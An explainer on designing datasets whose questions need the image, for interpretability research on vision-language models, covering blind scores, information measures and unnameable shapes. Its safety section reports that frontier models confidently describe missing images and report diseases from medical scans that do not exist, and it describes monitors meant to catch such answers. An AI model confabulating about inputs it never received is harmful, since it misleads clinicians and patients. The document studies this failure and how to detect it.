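# Building datasets that require vision, for interpretability research on vision-language models

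## Background: vision-language models, interpretability experiments and questions that need no image

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read charts and answer questions about medical scans. Interpretability researchers try to find out how a network arrives at its output by measuring the numbers inside it and by changing them to see how the output changes. A VLM contains a language model, which can answer many questions about a picture from the wording of the question alone. An experimenter who uses such questions may study how the network processes language and mistake the result for an account of how it processes images. To avoid this, researchers want datasets whose questions can't be answered without the image.

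### From image to answer

Many of the open VLMs that researchers take apart follow one plan, the adapter architecture. It joins an image encoder to a language model through a small connecting network, the adapter. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, set out the steps for LLaVA 1.5, a much-studied open model:

1. Preprocessing crops the image to a square, resizes it and cuts it into 576 patches.
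2. The image encoder turns the patches into 576 vectors (lists of numbers), one per patch. In LLaVA the encoder is CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions.
3. The adapter converts each vector into the format that the language model takes as input. The resulting vectors are the image tokens.
4. The words of the question become vectors too, the text tokens, and follow the image tokens in a single sequence.
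5. The language model, or decoder, passes this sequence through its layers. In each layer a mechanism called attention lets a token take in information from the tokens before it, but never from those after it.
6. At the final layer, the vector at the last position yields a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. That gives the next piece of the answer. The model adds it to the sequence and repeats the step.

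The image tokens come before the question, so the network processes them without access to it. The network has to pick out the part of the picture that the question is about later, at the text tokens or at the last token, and a good deal of VLM research is about where this happens. The language model holds more than 95% of the parameters of the smaller LLaVA 1.5 model, so most of what an experimenter can inspect is in the language model.

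### The tools, on one small example

Take a photograph of a red cube and the question "What colour is the cube?"

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors. To test for colour, a researcher could feed in several hundred pictures of cubes, record the vector at a chosen layer for each picture, and fit a classifier that predicts the colour from the vector. If the classifier works on new pictures, that layer contains information about colour, though the model may not use it. A flexible probe can also memorise its training examples. Sheta, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence*, used probes with a hidden layer, which are not strictly linear, so they trained a second probe on randomly shuffled labels and compared the two probes' performance. For one version of LLaVA, the difference was small but mostly statistically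 significant.

The logit lens applies step 6 early, converting the vector at any position and any layer into word probabilities as if it were the final vector. In the later layers, it might return "red" or "cube" at the patches that show the cube. Neo and colleagues got fragments such as "swe", "diam" and "cross" from a real photograph of a patterned sweater. But in 170 images with large objects, only 23.7% of the positions covering the object decoded to its name, even at the best layer for each image, so an illegible result proves little.

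Attention knockout prevents some tokens from attending to others. For example, one could block the last token from attending to the patches that show the cube, and check whether the model still answers "red". When Neo and colleagues did this in all layers at once, for an object's patches and their immediate neighbours, performance on their 100 questions fell by about a third. The remaining performance is hard to interpret. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) points out that a knockout tests whether a model can answer without a connection, and a model that can may have switched to another route when the connection was blocked.

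Activation patching comes closer to what the model ordinarily does. It uses two runs with the same question but different images, such as a red cube and a blue cube. The experimenter copies internal values at chosen positions and layers from the blue run into the red run, which then continues. If the answer changes to "blue", the copied values carried the colour. The restoration score measures the size of the effect. It is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if "blue" becomes as probable as it was in the blue run.

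A circuit is the small set of components that accounts for most of a model's performance on a task. In *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025), the components are attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) and single neurons. The procedure estimates how much each component's value matters to the answer, keeps the highest-scoring components, and overwrites the rest with values from a prompt that has a different answer. The circuit is the smallest set that preserves over 80% of the model's preference for the right answer, and the share preserved is called faithfulness. On average, circuits contained about 15% of the components for picture tasks and 7% for the same tasks in text.

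### How a language circuit passes for a visual one

Suppose a researcher collects a few hundred ordinary photographs of fire engines, school buses, frogs and so on, each with a question such as "What colour is the fire engine?" The model answers 95% of the questions correctly. The researcher then pairs each prompt with a random one that has a different answer, which is a common way to set up a circuit search, so the fire engine may be paired with the school bus. The search finds some attention heads that carry the words "fire engine" to the last token and some neurons that raise the probability of "red". The researcher's paper reports these as a colour-recognition circuit with 90% faithfulness.

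That circuit doesn't need the photograph. A language model given only the question would also answer "red", quite possibly using the same components. The other tools would not necessarily reveal this. A probe at the last token would find "red", and the logit lens would show "red" gaining probability layer by layer. A knockout between the image tokens and the last token would leave the answer intact, which might lead the researcher to conclude wrongly that the colour must travel from the picture through the question's tokens. Changing the photograph while keeping the question the same would expose the mistake, but a collection of ordinary photographs contains very few green fire engines to use for this test.

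The example is invented, but there is evidence that the confusion is a live risk. Nikankin and colleagues built five tasks in two versions each, such as counting the bananas in a picture and counting the word "banana" in a list, and then exchanged parts of the circuits between versions. They could swap the parts at the question's tokens, or at the last token, with little loss of performance. Only the parts that handled the picture or the list resisted the exchange. So the later stretches of a circuit do much the same job whether the information came from pixels or from words, and finding them says nothing about which it was. (The components themselves overlap rather little between versions. That would help a researcher who had both circuits to compare, and most have one.)

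Neo and colleagues guarded against this before starting their experiments. They copied each image, covered the target object in the copy with noise, and kept the image only if the model named the object in the original but not in the copy. Their filters left 4,318 images. Such a check belongs at the start of an experiment because it relies only on the model's behaviour and needs no theory of its internals.

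### Blind score, chance level and vision gap

The easiest check on a whole dataset is to have a model answer its questions without the images. The model's accuracy on this test is the blind score, which is hard to interpret without the chance level, the accuracy expected from random guessing among the permitted answers. The vision gap is accuracy with the image minus the blind score. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) call this the "vision-blind gap" in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*.

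*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) gives all three numbers for LLaVA 1.5 on two popular benchmarks. MMMU consists of college-level exam questions with figures, and SEED is a more general test of image understanding. Salazar and colleagues provide a useful contrast with a set of drawings in which one coloured shape lies above, below, left or right of another.

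| Model and dataset | With image | Blind score | Chance level | Vision gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 (7B) on MMMU | 34.4 | 29.9 | 22.1 | 4.5 |
| LLaVA 1.5 (7B) on SEED | 65.6 | 37.5 | 24.3 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B on positions of shapes | 100.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 75.0 |

LLaVA scores 12.3 points above chance on MMMU with the images and 7.8 points above chance without them. Its language model, tested on its own, scores 29.9, the same as LLaVA without the images. An interpretability study of LLaVA on MMMU would therefore mostly be a study of its language model.

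SEED looks much better, but the vision gap is an average over questions, while an interpretability experiment uses particular ones. A benchmark with a gap of 28 points can still contain many questions that, like the fire engine one, need no image. The chance level is also imperfect because it is calculated as if all permitted answers were equally common. When they aren't, a model can beat chance by always giving the most common answer.

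### A short history

Questions that need no image were a problem before today's vision-language models. The survey *Visual Question Answering using Deep Learning* (2019) lists DAQUAR, with 1,449 images, as the first dataset of questions about images. *VQA* (2015), which set the pattern for later datasets, introduced 614,163 questions about 204,721 photographs. The crowd workers had instructions to write questions that require the image, but a network that read only the question still scored 48.76%. The same kind of network with the image added scored 53.74%, and answering "yes" to everything scored 29.66%.

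People scored 83.30% with the image and 40.81% without it, so the network did better than people when neither had the image. The people probably had more common sense than the network, so its advantage presumably came from having learned which answers are likely in this dataset. The benefit of the image also varied widely between kinds of question. Adding it raised a simple model's accuracy from 38% to 81% on questions beginning "What sport", made almost no difference on "Is there" questions (86.5% without, 86.4% with), and slightly lowered accuracy on "How many" questions.

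In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) repeat an explanation for why some questions can be answered without the image. Workers could see the photograph while writing their questions, and people tend to ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture when there is one. For questions starting "Do you see a", answering "yes" without seeing the image was correct 87% of the time. To address this, they found a second, similar image with a different answer for each question.

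Large language models can also answer many visual questions without the image, but for a different reason. The networks of 2015 had to learn shortcuts from the dataset's own questions and answers, whereas a language model already has knowledge of the world. For example, *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* found the question "What is the capital of Nebraska?" in an existing visual benchmark. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reported high scores for frontier models without images across general and medical benchmarks.

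The reason training does not stop models from ignoring the image is less settled. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) hypothesises that the usual training objective hardly penalises them for it. If the question nearly determines the answer, a model that ignores the image has almost as low an error as one that uses it. The language side already works well when training begins, so it leaves little error for the vision side to learn from. If this is right, more data of the same kind would not help.

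Interpretability research started later on VLMs than on language models. Early work on vision and language, around 2021, looked at CLIP, which matches pictures with text and does not generate answers. Work on generative VLMs picked up from 2024, mostly with methods borrowed from language models, but *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* still found a substantial gap between interpretability research on language models and on multimodal models. In 2025, Sheta and colleagues released a toolkit covering 16 base VLMs; every earlier VLM toolkit they knew of supported only one model. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (October 2025) stated that most interpretability studies still concerned purely language-based models.

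Research has moved quickly. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* appeared in February 2026, and in October *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* listed causal studies of video models and internal studies of models that control robots. But the methods were borrowed from work on text-only models, where all the evidence arrives as text, so they had no step for checking which input an answer came from.

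### Why it bears on safety

A hospital or regulator may want to know whether a model's statement about a scan is based on the scan. They can't determine this from the model's own explanation. Asadi and colleagues asked frontier models from late 2025 questions about images without attaching any. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time, and these descriptions were not noticeably different from descriptions of real images. When asked for diagnoses from medical images that did not exist, Gemini 3 Pro tended to report disease, including heart attacks and melanoma. A failed upload could create the same situation, and neither the doctor nor the patient would get a warning.

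*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, 2026) automatically monitors VLMs by using a separate copy of CLIP to check whether the picture fits the question before an answer goes out. Across 14 VLMs, between 57.3% and 75.0% of the test cases produced unsupported answers without the check, which cut this to 7.5%. The check catches blank or irrelevant pictures, but it can't show whether the VLM used a relevant picture at all, because it doesn't examine the VLM's internals.

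In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) trained probes to separate answers that rest on the image from answers that only appear to, with the image present in both cases. On matched pairs of answers from a 32-billion-parameter model, a plain linear probe on the model's main internal vectors was right 72% of the time for radiology questions and 58% for a broad exam benchmark, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes that compared the two answers in a pair did much better, but a monitor in use would have only one answer and could not make that comparison.

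The labels are the weak point, because nobody can directly observe whether an answer came from the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues instead counted an answer as ungrounded if the model gave the same answer, in similar words, with the image removed. If a model used the image to answer that a fire engine is red, but would also have guessed "red" without it, its answer is wrongly labelled ungrounded. The label can be trusted only on questions where using the image leads to a different answer than guessing.

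## Deciding what it means for a task to require vision

To collect questions on which looking and guessing lead to different answers, a dataset builder has to decide what the guesser may know. Someone who can't see a photograph may still have the question, the answer options, a caption or a long, careful description. The more of this information a guesser can have without being able to work out the answer, the more strongly the task requires vision.

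### Four requirements, from weakest to strongest

The weakest requirement is that the question alone doesn't give the answer. "Which animal is behind the fence?" meets this requirement, unlike "What colour is the fire engine?" But if the options for the animal question are "goat", "Tuesday", "seven" and "copper", the question and options together give the answer, because only one option is an animal. Changing the options to "goat", "sheep", "pony" and "calf" fixes this.

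The repaired question still doesn't require vision if a caption is available, because the caption "a goat looks through a wooden fence" contains the answer. Asking which of the goat's horns bends further outward would probably still require vision, because few captions mention such details.

The strongest requirement is that no practical text description of the image gives the answer. A full list of pixel values would describe any image completely, so the builder has to set a limit, such as 200 words by a writer who hasn't seen the question. A writer who has seen it could just describe the detail it asks about. Matching an irregular outline to the right one among four similar outlines might meet this requirement.

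| Name | What fails to give the answer | Interpretability question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Question-proof | The question | Does a free-form answer depend on the image at all? |
| Option-proof | The question and options | Where does information from the image travel on its way to the answer? |
| Caption-proof | The above and an ordinary caption | Does the model keep visual details beyond the names of the main objects? |
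| Description-proof | The above and any description within the stated limit | Does the language model work with visual information that it has not turned into words? |

An option-proof task is enough for tracing the route that visual information takes through a model. If patching in activations from a run on a sheep picture changes the model's answer from "goat" to "sheep", those activations must carry information from the picture. But this doesn't show that the later layers do any visual processing. The model may convert the image patches showing the goat into something close to the word "goat" early on, then process the rest as it would text. That would fit Nikankin and colleagues' finding that the later parts of picture and text circuits are interchangeable. Supporting a claim about how a model compares shapes requires a task that can't be solved from a word like "goat" alone.

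It makes sense to choose the weakest requirement that still supports the intended claim, because a stricter one may make the task too hard for the model. A circuit search needs a task that the model performs well, and small open models may fail at matching outlines altogether.

### How much the image has to supply

Information theory turns these requirements into a quantity. Write A for the answer, V for the image and T for the text available to the guesser. The information that the image adds once the text is known is

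I(A; V | T) = H(A | T) − H(A | T, V)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is calculated as −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible answers and averaged over the cases. It is 0 when the answer is certain and 1 for a fair coin toss. The image matters if the difference is above zero. Going down the table, T grows to include first the question, then the options, then a caption, then a longer description.

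Suppose a question has four possible colours, and the text makes red 70% likely and the others 10% each. The uncertainty before seeing the image is

−(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.36 bits

If the image always determines the colour, it removes all 1.36 bits of uncertainty. With four equally likely colours, it would remove 2 bits. A blind model that always answers "red" scores 70% in the skewed case, so even a perfect VLM can have a vision gap of only 30 points, compared with 75 points in the uniform case.

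Bits and blind scores measure different things. If red had a probability of 70% and blue had 30%, the blind score would still be 70%, but the image would supply only 0.88 bits.

Individual pictures also differ from the average. A picture of a red object raises the probability of the right answer from 0.7 to 1, a gain of 0.51 bits, while a picture of a green one raises it from 0.1 to 1, a gain of 3.32 bits. Most pictures in this dataset would therefore be poor material for an experiment, and most of the information would come from the 30% that contradict the guess.

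### What comes from the image, the text or both

Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, divides the information about an answer according to its source. Redundant information is available from either the image or the text. Unique information is available from only one of them. Joint information, also called synergy, appears only when the two are combined.

For example, suppose every picture contains a circle and a square, one red and one blue, and each question asks for the colour of either the circle or the square. If the builder balances all the combinations, red and blue are equally likely given only the picture or only the question. Together, the picture and question determine the answer, so the answer's one bit of information is entirely joint. If every question asked about the circle, that bit would be unique to the image. I(A; V | T) includes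 both cases, because it equals the image's unique information plus the joint information. It excludes redundant information, such as the fact that an ordinary fire engine is red. A separate check is needed to find pictures that reveal the answer without the question.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPID*, applied the idea to 11,372 questions from 14 benchmarks. They had Claude Opus 5 sort the questions into four types. It received the question, the options, any hint and the correct answer, but not the image. A diagram of a food web can illustrate all four:

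- **Text-sufficient:** "Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?" General knowledge settles this.
- **Text-prior:** "What happens to the foxes if the rabbits die out?" A decline is likely, but this diagram may show that foxes have plenty of other prey.
- **Visual-observation:** "How many arrows point to the fox?" The text only directs the reader to something in the diagram.
- **Joint-evidence:** "A pupil claims that the owl eats more kinds of animal than the fox. Is this right?" The text supplies a claim to check against the diagram.

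The fire engine question is text-prior, since a photograph of a green one would overturn the guess.

Kim and colleagues then replaced the images with blank ones and measured how much accuracy fell. They also searched inside 22 VLMs, with about 2 to 8 billion parameters each, for traces of the different kinds of information. The last two columns below give the results, relative to all the answer-related information they measured at the last input token.

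| Question type | Share of questions | Accuracy lost with blank image (points) | Vision-unique measure | Joint measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-sufficient | 14.7% | 3.9 | 1.15 | 2.24 |
| Text-prior | 5.0% | 19.3 | 1.17 | 3.27 |
| Visual-observation | 59.3% | 35.4 | 1.34 | 3.56 |
| Joint-evidence | 20.9% | 28.9 | 1.13 | 3.55 |

The blank-image results support the labels. The mix of labels varies widely between benchmarks. All 700 questions from POPE, which asks whether an object is present, were labeled visual-observation, while 406 of 700 from ScienceQA were labeled text-sufficient. But an annotator that judges questions one at a time can't detect regularities across a dataset. It would presumably label "Do you see a clock tower?" as visual-observation, even though "yes" is usually the right answer to such questions in the VQA dataset. The labels are useful for a first sorting, but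 a blind test is still necessary afterward.

Kim and colleagues based their internal measures on the geometry of the token vectors. At a given layer, they found the main directions along which the image tokens vary and removed those along which the text tokens also vary, leaving the vision-unique part of the space. They kept only the component of the last token's vector in that part and measured how closely it was related to the correct answer. For the joint measure, they used the space outside the main directions of both image and text tokens, and subtracted the result for mismatched images from the result for the correct images.

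As one would hope, visual-observation questions had the highest vision-unique value and text-sufficient questions had the lowest joint value. The results for joint-evidence questions fit expectations less well. These questions had the lowest vision-unique value, and their joint value was no higher than that of visual-observation questions. One likely reason is that swapping the image destroys its unique information along with the joint information, so the joint measure can't separate the two. Also, in the original theory the parts add up to the total, whereas here a single part can exceed it. The measures can therefore help compare types of question, but they can't show what fraction of an answer came from the image.

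In one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, correct answers to visual-observation and joint-evidence questions had a stronger vision-unique component than wrong answers, while the other two question types showed the reverse. This suggested that amplifying the image tokens along the vision-unique directions might improve accuracy. Doing so raised accuracy by 9.6 points on joint-evidence questions and 4.2 on visual-observation questions, but also by 3.5 on text-sufficient ones, which is odd for a purely visual effect. The gains also varied widely across models. When a fixed rule chose the strength and layer, three closely related models gained 22 to 45 points on average, while the other 19 averaged a gain of about 0.8. This is fairly weak evidence that these directions carry what vision adds in VLMs generally.

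### Coming with an image and needing one

A benchmark can include an image with every question and still be a poor test of vision. In *KMMMU*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,466 questions with images from Korean civil-service tests, technical qualifications and academic olympiads. They started with about 68,000 questions, gave them with their images to four VLMs in turn, and discarded those that each model answered correctly.

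This filter selects for difficulty, so it would keep a hard legal question with a decorative picture and remove an easy question that nobody could answer without the image. To select for questions that need the image, MMMU-Pro, a revised version of the MMMU benchmark, removed questions that at least three of four language models could answer from the text.

In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the image is a box of regulation text about quarrying permits with two gaps, and the question asks which pair of values belongs in them. The box can be fully transcribed, so a text-only model given the transcript would lose nothing. It might not even need the transcript, because the question names the law and the options list the candidate values. Of the 3,466 questions, 68.75% have text in the image, but these may not all be transcribable, since the text may label a circuit or a map whose layout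 matters.

Interpretability researchers still need to run a blind test on a hard multimodal benchmark, because models can score low for reasons other than vision. The best open-weight model that Lee and colleagues tested reached 42.05%, but many of the errors they inspected came from unfamiliar legal categories or technical terms. When they translated the question and options of 200 Korea-specific items into English and left the images unchanged, GPT-5's score fell from 42.5% to 29.0%. This is a reasonable result for their benchmark, which they designed to test expert knowledge in Korean.

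### Which tools "text-only" allows

So far, the guesser has had only text to read. A language model with a code interpreter and access to the image file could also get information from the image, even without an image encoder. If asked for the colour of the cube, it could write a script that averages the pixels in the middle of the picture, get the output "200, 30, 25" and answer "red". That output is in effect a description tailored to the question, which the 200-word limit was meant to rule out. Clean synthetic drawings, a common choice for interpretability work, are especially easy to measure this way.

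Code makes a large difference even to models that can see. In *VIALS*, Lau, Udumulla and colleagues (2026) tested models on 161 questions about laboratory images such as gels, cell counts and plasmid maps. Each model answered every question three times directly and three times with tools to crop, enlarge and measure the image. With the tools, Claude Opus 5's average score rose from 24.4% to 65.8% and Kimi K3's from 20.9% to 64.2%. The weaker GLM-4.6V fell from 10.8% to 7.0%, so a model must also be able to use the tools well to benefit from them.

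Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a November run of the same questions with code and image inspection, shows that models can reach the same answer in different ways. One question asks for the weight range of a protein spot on a gel, which the reader has to judge against a scale. GPT-6 Astra opened the image, enlarged it once and answered correctly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also looked at enlargements, but then measured the positions of the reference bands and calculated a weight of 48.7 kilodaltons, within the correct range of 40 to 50. An experimenter who patched image tokens in the second case could miss the deciding step, because the calculated number reached the model as text. Artificial Analysis also examines models without native vision, which can learn about an image only through such text.

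A text-only model can also call a vision model. Classmethod's *I tried attaching eyes and ears to DeepSeek V4 Flash* describes a set of tools for such a text-only model. One tool returns the image itself, which the model can't use. Others send the image to a separate vision model and return its answer or the text it recognised. DeepSeek would then be answering from text, but the system as a whole would still be processing the image.

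A report of a "text-only" score should state whether the model could run code, open the image file, use text recognition or call another model. Most interpretability experiments study a single open model that receives one prompt and has no tools, so the model should have no tools in the blind test either. If a frontier model uses tools to solve the task from the image file, its success shows that code can extract the answer, but it is no evidence that the smaller open model could have guessed it.

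## Choosing visual content that words do not capture

A model may be able to solve a question mostly through language even if the question cannot be answered from the options alone. Suppose one picture shows a star labelled REF, and a second picture shows a star, a circle, a square and a triangle labelled A to D. Asked which shape matches REF, a model can name each shape and look for the name that occurs twice, which is a text task. If the four shapes were irregular outlines instead, there would be no ready-made names to match.

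### Matching by name

Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, measured how much models depend on this route. All their items had a reference in one image and four candidates in another, so the chance level was 25%. They compared nameable and unnameable content of four kinds:

- Object parts in photographs, from a dataset called SPair-71k. In 11,362 items the reference point had a common name, such as a bicycle's pedal. In 11,792 it had none, such as the joint between a bicycle's head tube and top tube.
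- Drawn shapes. Ten common ones, such as a square and a star, competed with "squiggles", which are smooth curves through randomly placed anchor points.
- Faces of celebrities whom the model could identify, and of AI-generated strangers. The same image generator produced the test pictures for both groups.
- Paintings by artists whom the model could or couldn't identify, with the task of matching the style.

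The model answered either directly or after reasoning in writing. A third measure, the internal readout, compared the model's vectors for the patches around the reference with those around each candidate and picked the most similar candidate, without using the model's answer. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B in per cent, using the best layer for the readout.

| Content | Direct answer | After written reasoning | Internal readout |
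|---|---|---|---|
| Object parts with a name | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| Object parts without a name | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| Common shapes | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Squiggles | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |
| Celebrity faces | 83.9 | 85.2 | 92.8 |
| Unknown faces | 65.7 | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| Paintings by recognised artists | 72.0 | 73.0 | 68.2 |
| Paintings by unrecognised artists | 47.8 | 37.2 | 51.2 |

Written reasoning made the model much worse on squiggles. An example from the 2-billion-parameter version suggests why. It described the reference as a tangled mass with a roof-like top, described a wrong candidate as having the same top, and chose that candidate. This smaller model scored 29.0% on squiggles when answering directly, but the readout reached 74.2%.

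The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of naming. The readout also does worse on unnamed parts and unknown faces, so these are probably harder to tell apart visually. For faces, the readout beats the 8B model's best answers by nearly the same margin for celebrities (7.6 points) and strangers (8.4 points). Two small models, InternVL3.5-2B and Gemma 3 4B, didn't show the wider gap for unnamed object parts, but their direct answers were close to chance. The shapes provide the clearest contrast.

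The logit lens showed labels forming inside the model. At a patch of a star in Gemma 3 12B, the decoded word was unrelated to the picture up to about layer 30. Words such as "triangle" and "pointed" then appeared, followed by "star" at around layer 34 and "five" in the deepest layers. A patch of a squiggle decoded to "legs". To compare whole shapes, Shahgir and colleagues collected the set of top decoded words for each one and calculated the Jaccard distance between the sets:

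D(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The distance between two shapes is 0 if they decode to the same words and 1 if they have no words in common. From layer 4 onward, the average distance was larger between common shapes than between squiggles. This is consistent with names helping the model tell shapes apart, but common shapes could also decode to more different words because they look more different from each other.

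To test the idea by intervention, Shahgir and colleagues taught two models names for ten squiggles. The training used single images with at most two shapes in each, so the models never practised comparing shapes across images. Accuracy on the original matching task then rose:

| Names taught | Qwen3-VL-2B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 | 30.5 |
| Random strings, such as "0QK2Z2" | 62.8 | 65.1 |
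| Human names, such as "Mary" | 70.2 | 41.0 |
| Ordinary objects, such as "anchor" | 86.0 | 50.5 |

In its written reasoning, Qwen now labeled the reference a stack of bricks, identified another stack of bricks among the candidates and chose it. This is good evidence that a model can use labels when it has them, but weaker evidence that labels alone produced the gain, because the internal readout improved too. Learning the names may have made the vectors for these ten shapes more distinct. The two models also benefited most from different kinds of names.

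Finetuning on the matching task itself worked even better. After training on 1,000 pairs of images with squiggles, both models scored 98.7% on new squiggles of the same complexity. They also scored at least 99% on simple mazes, which they had not seen in training and had no names for. On the most complex mazes, Qwen rose from 24.0% to 62.8% and Gemma from 28.0% to 81.1%. Qwen's Jaccard distances were smaller than after it had learned the ordinary names, even though its accuracy was higher. It had apparently learned to compare shapes without labelling them. The architecture therefore allows direct comparison, but ordinary training doesn't seem to teach it well.

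### Visual information that the answer leaves out

The internal readouts above build on Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, who compared VLMs with their own image encoders. They used four VLMs that differed in their encoders, with the encoder and the language model frozen and only the adapter trained. For most tasks, the encoder "answered" by a simple comparison of its vectors, such as choosing the candidate point most similar to the reference. These are the results for the VLM with the DINOv2 encoder, in per cent:

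| Task | Chance | Encoder alone | Full VLM | VLM with blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same part on a different object | 25 | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Same point in another view of a scene | 25 | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Which object is closer | 50 | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Parts with the same function | 25 | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Which painting has the same style | 50 | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Which object is the odd one out | 32.5 | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |

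Here, a vision gap close to zero often means that the model can't do the task, since it scores at or below chance both with and without the image. Such a task may require vision, but it is useless for finding out how this model sees. In other tasks, a gap this small usually suggests that the text reveals the answer.

Fu and colleagues tested three possible points of failure. They first checked whether the adapter or the language model degraded the visual information, in which case the simple comparison should stop working in later layers. It mostly kept working, with some sharp drops in the final layer. They then tried to improve the prompt by training up to ten extra vectors to place before it, using 1,000 examples per task, but this helped little. Finally, they finetuned the encoder, the adapter and the language model separately, each with 16.7 million trainable parameters and 5,000 examples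 per task. Finetuning the language model gave the largest improvement on most tasks.

It also made the model pay more attention to the marked points on the correspondence tasks and reduced its bias towards particular answer letters. When the task was to match parts of different objects, the distance between the distributions of the model's answers and the correct answers fell from 0.337 to 0.078, where 0 means identical. Fu and colleagues concluded that the language model leaves available visual information unused and relies on its own biases instead.

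Other results support this, with limits. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026), changing the part of the image that the question was about left the output the same on 40% to 97% of samples from perception benchmarks, even when a probe on the encoder detected the change. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* found that perceptual information went unused on a third of the art-style questions in the BLINK benchmark, but also that the language model held less visual information than the original encoder on several tasks. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) recovered counts well from the encoders' averaged features, but rarely the complete answers to two of its tasks, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model had encoded the right one.

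The comparison between the VLM and the encoder also favours the encoder, because Fu and colleagues gave the encoder the exact locations of the marked points, which the VLM had to find, and trained a separate decoder for depth. In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhang (2026) made a fairer comparison by training a probe only on the position from which the model produces its answer. On squiggles, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 41% correctly, the probe reached 64%, and a readout with the locations supplied reached 100%. The 100% means little, because each correct candidate was an exact copy of the reference and the readout only had to detect identical pixels.

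With the fairer probe, names raised the probe's score and the score of Qwen's answers by about the same amount, so the gap between the two differed by only 1.8 points between squiggles and nameable shapes. Qwen could also name the reference shape and find the letter of a named shape. Given its accuracy on each step, doing one after the other should give about 82%. It scored only 63% on the combined question, so even with nameable shapes it didn't reliably match by name when answering directly.

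On object parts in photographs, Zhang found no hidden answer, since the probe scored 43.3% and the model 43.8%. A readout from the image tokens did about 16 points better, so the information was there but the model had not made the comparison. This supports Fu and colleagues' broad conclusion but weakens the claim that missing names explain the gap. Names do make these tasks easier, so a dataset builder still has good reason to control them. Zhang's results also give a reason to avoid exact copies. If the matching shape were redrawn at another size, angle or line thickness, matching identical pixels would not be enough to solve the task.

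### Five kinds of content

The general aim is for the correct and incorrect options to get the same label. If all four options are squiggles, the label "squiggle" doesn't help to choose between them.

| Content | Example question | Why words fall short | Checking that people can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel shapes | Which outline matches the reference? | No common name, and a short description fits several outlines | Untimed matching at several levels of complexity |
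| Correspondence | Where is this point in the other view? | Most points on a surface belong to no named part | Several people choose independently, and the builder drops points on which they disagree |
| Depth | Does this dotted surface fold towards the viewer or away? | The evidence is a gradual change in the dots | Separate scores for each slant and field of view |
| Fine geometry | Is this character a rotated copy or a mirror image? | Both versions have the same name | Untimed judgements, scored separately for each angle and for copies and mirror images |
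| Texture | Which of three patches is the odd one out? | The difference lies in statistics spread over the whole patch | A brief greyscale display with no time to search |

**Novel shapes.** Unfamiliar writing is an alternative to squiggles. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) asked models whether two images showed the same handwritten character at different sizes, using 1,623 characters from 50 scripts. Six models scored above 98% on letters in Times New Roman, but between 74% and 83% on the handwritten characters. Some scripts are more familiar than others, though. Qwen2.5-VL-7B recognised 70.8% of matching pairs in Greek and 3.9% in Braille.

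A builder should therefore ask the model under study to name every shape, several times and in different positions. Even an incorrect name can be a problem. If the model consistently calls one outline "a rabbit" and none of the others, it can match that outline by name.

**Correspondence.** A point without a common name may still have a description, such as the joint between a bicycle's head tube and top tube. In the previous section's terms, it may be caption-proof but not description-proof. *SOCO* (Dünkel, Sunagad and colleagues, 2026) provides a description of every point in its dataset, such as the centre of the front left wheel of a bus. The best VLM chose the right point 54.0% of the time when given the description, and 34.2% when shown the point marked in another image. Matching DINOv2 vectors achieved 81.0%.

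Points far from any landmark would be harder to describe in words, but people might not agree on where the matching points are on a different object. Even with clear definitions, Dünkel and colleagues had to make larger corrections to 6.8% of their annotations, some because of confusion between left and right. Using two views of the same scene avoids this problem, because geometry determines the correct match for any point. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 77% on such a task in Zhang's tests, high enough to make it a reasonable candidate for a circuit search.

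The markers also need to be tested without the images. When Zhang replaced everything except the markers with grey, a readout from one model's image tokens still scored 78.0% on the two-view task, compared with 80.4% when the images were present. The two views are similar, so a marker's position presumably reveals much of the answer. Shifting or cropping one view by a random amount would make position less predictive of the answer.

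**Depth.** Testing depth with ordinary photographs reintroduces objects that words can name. Fu and colleagues asked, for example, whether a table or a bookcase was closer, and their four VLMs scored 59% to 62% with a blank image. *Anchored, Not Graded* (Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues, 2026) instead used drawings of two dotted surfaces meeting at an angle, without shading, colour or outlines. The only evidence of depth was the way the dots changed across the picture.

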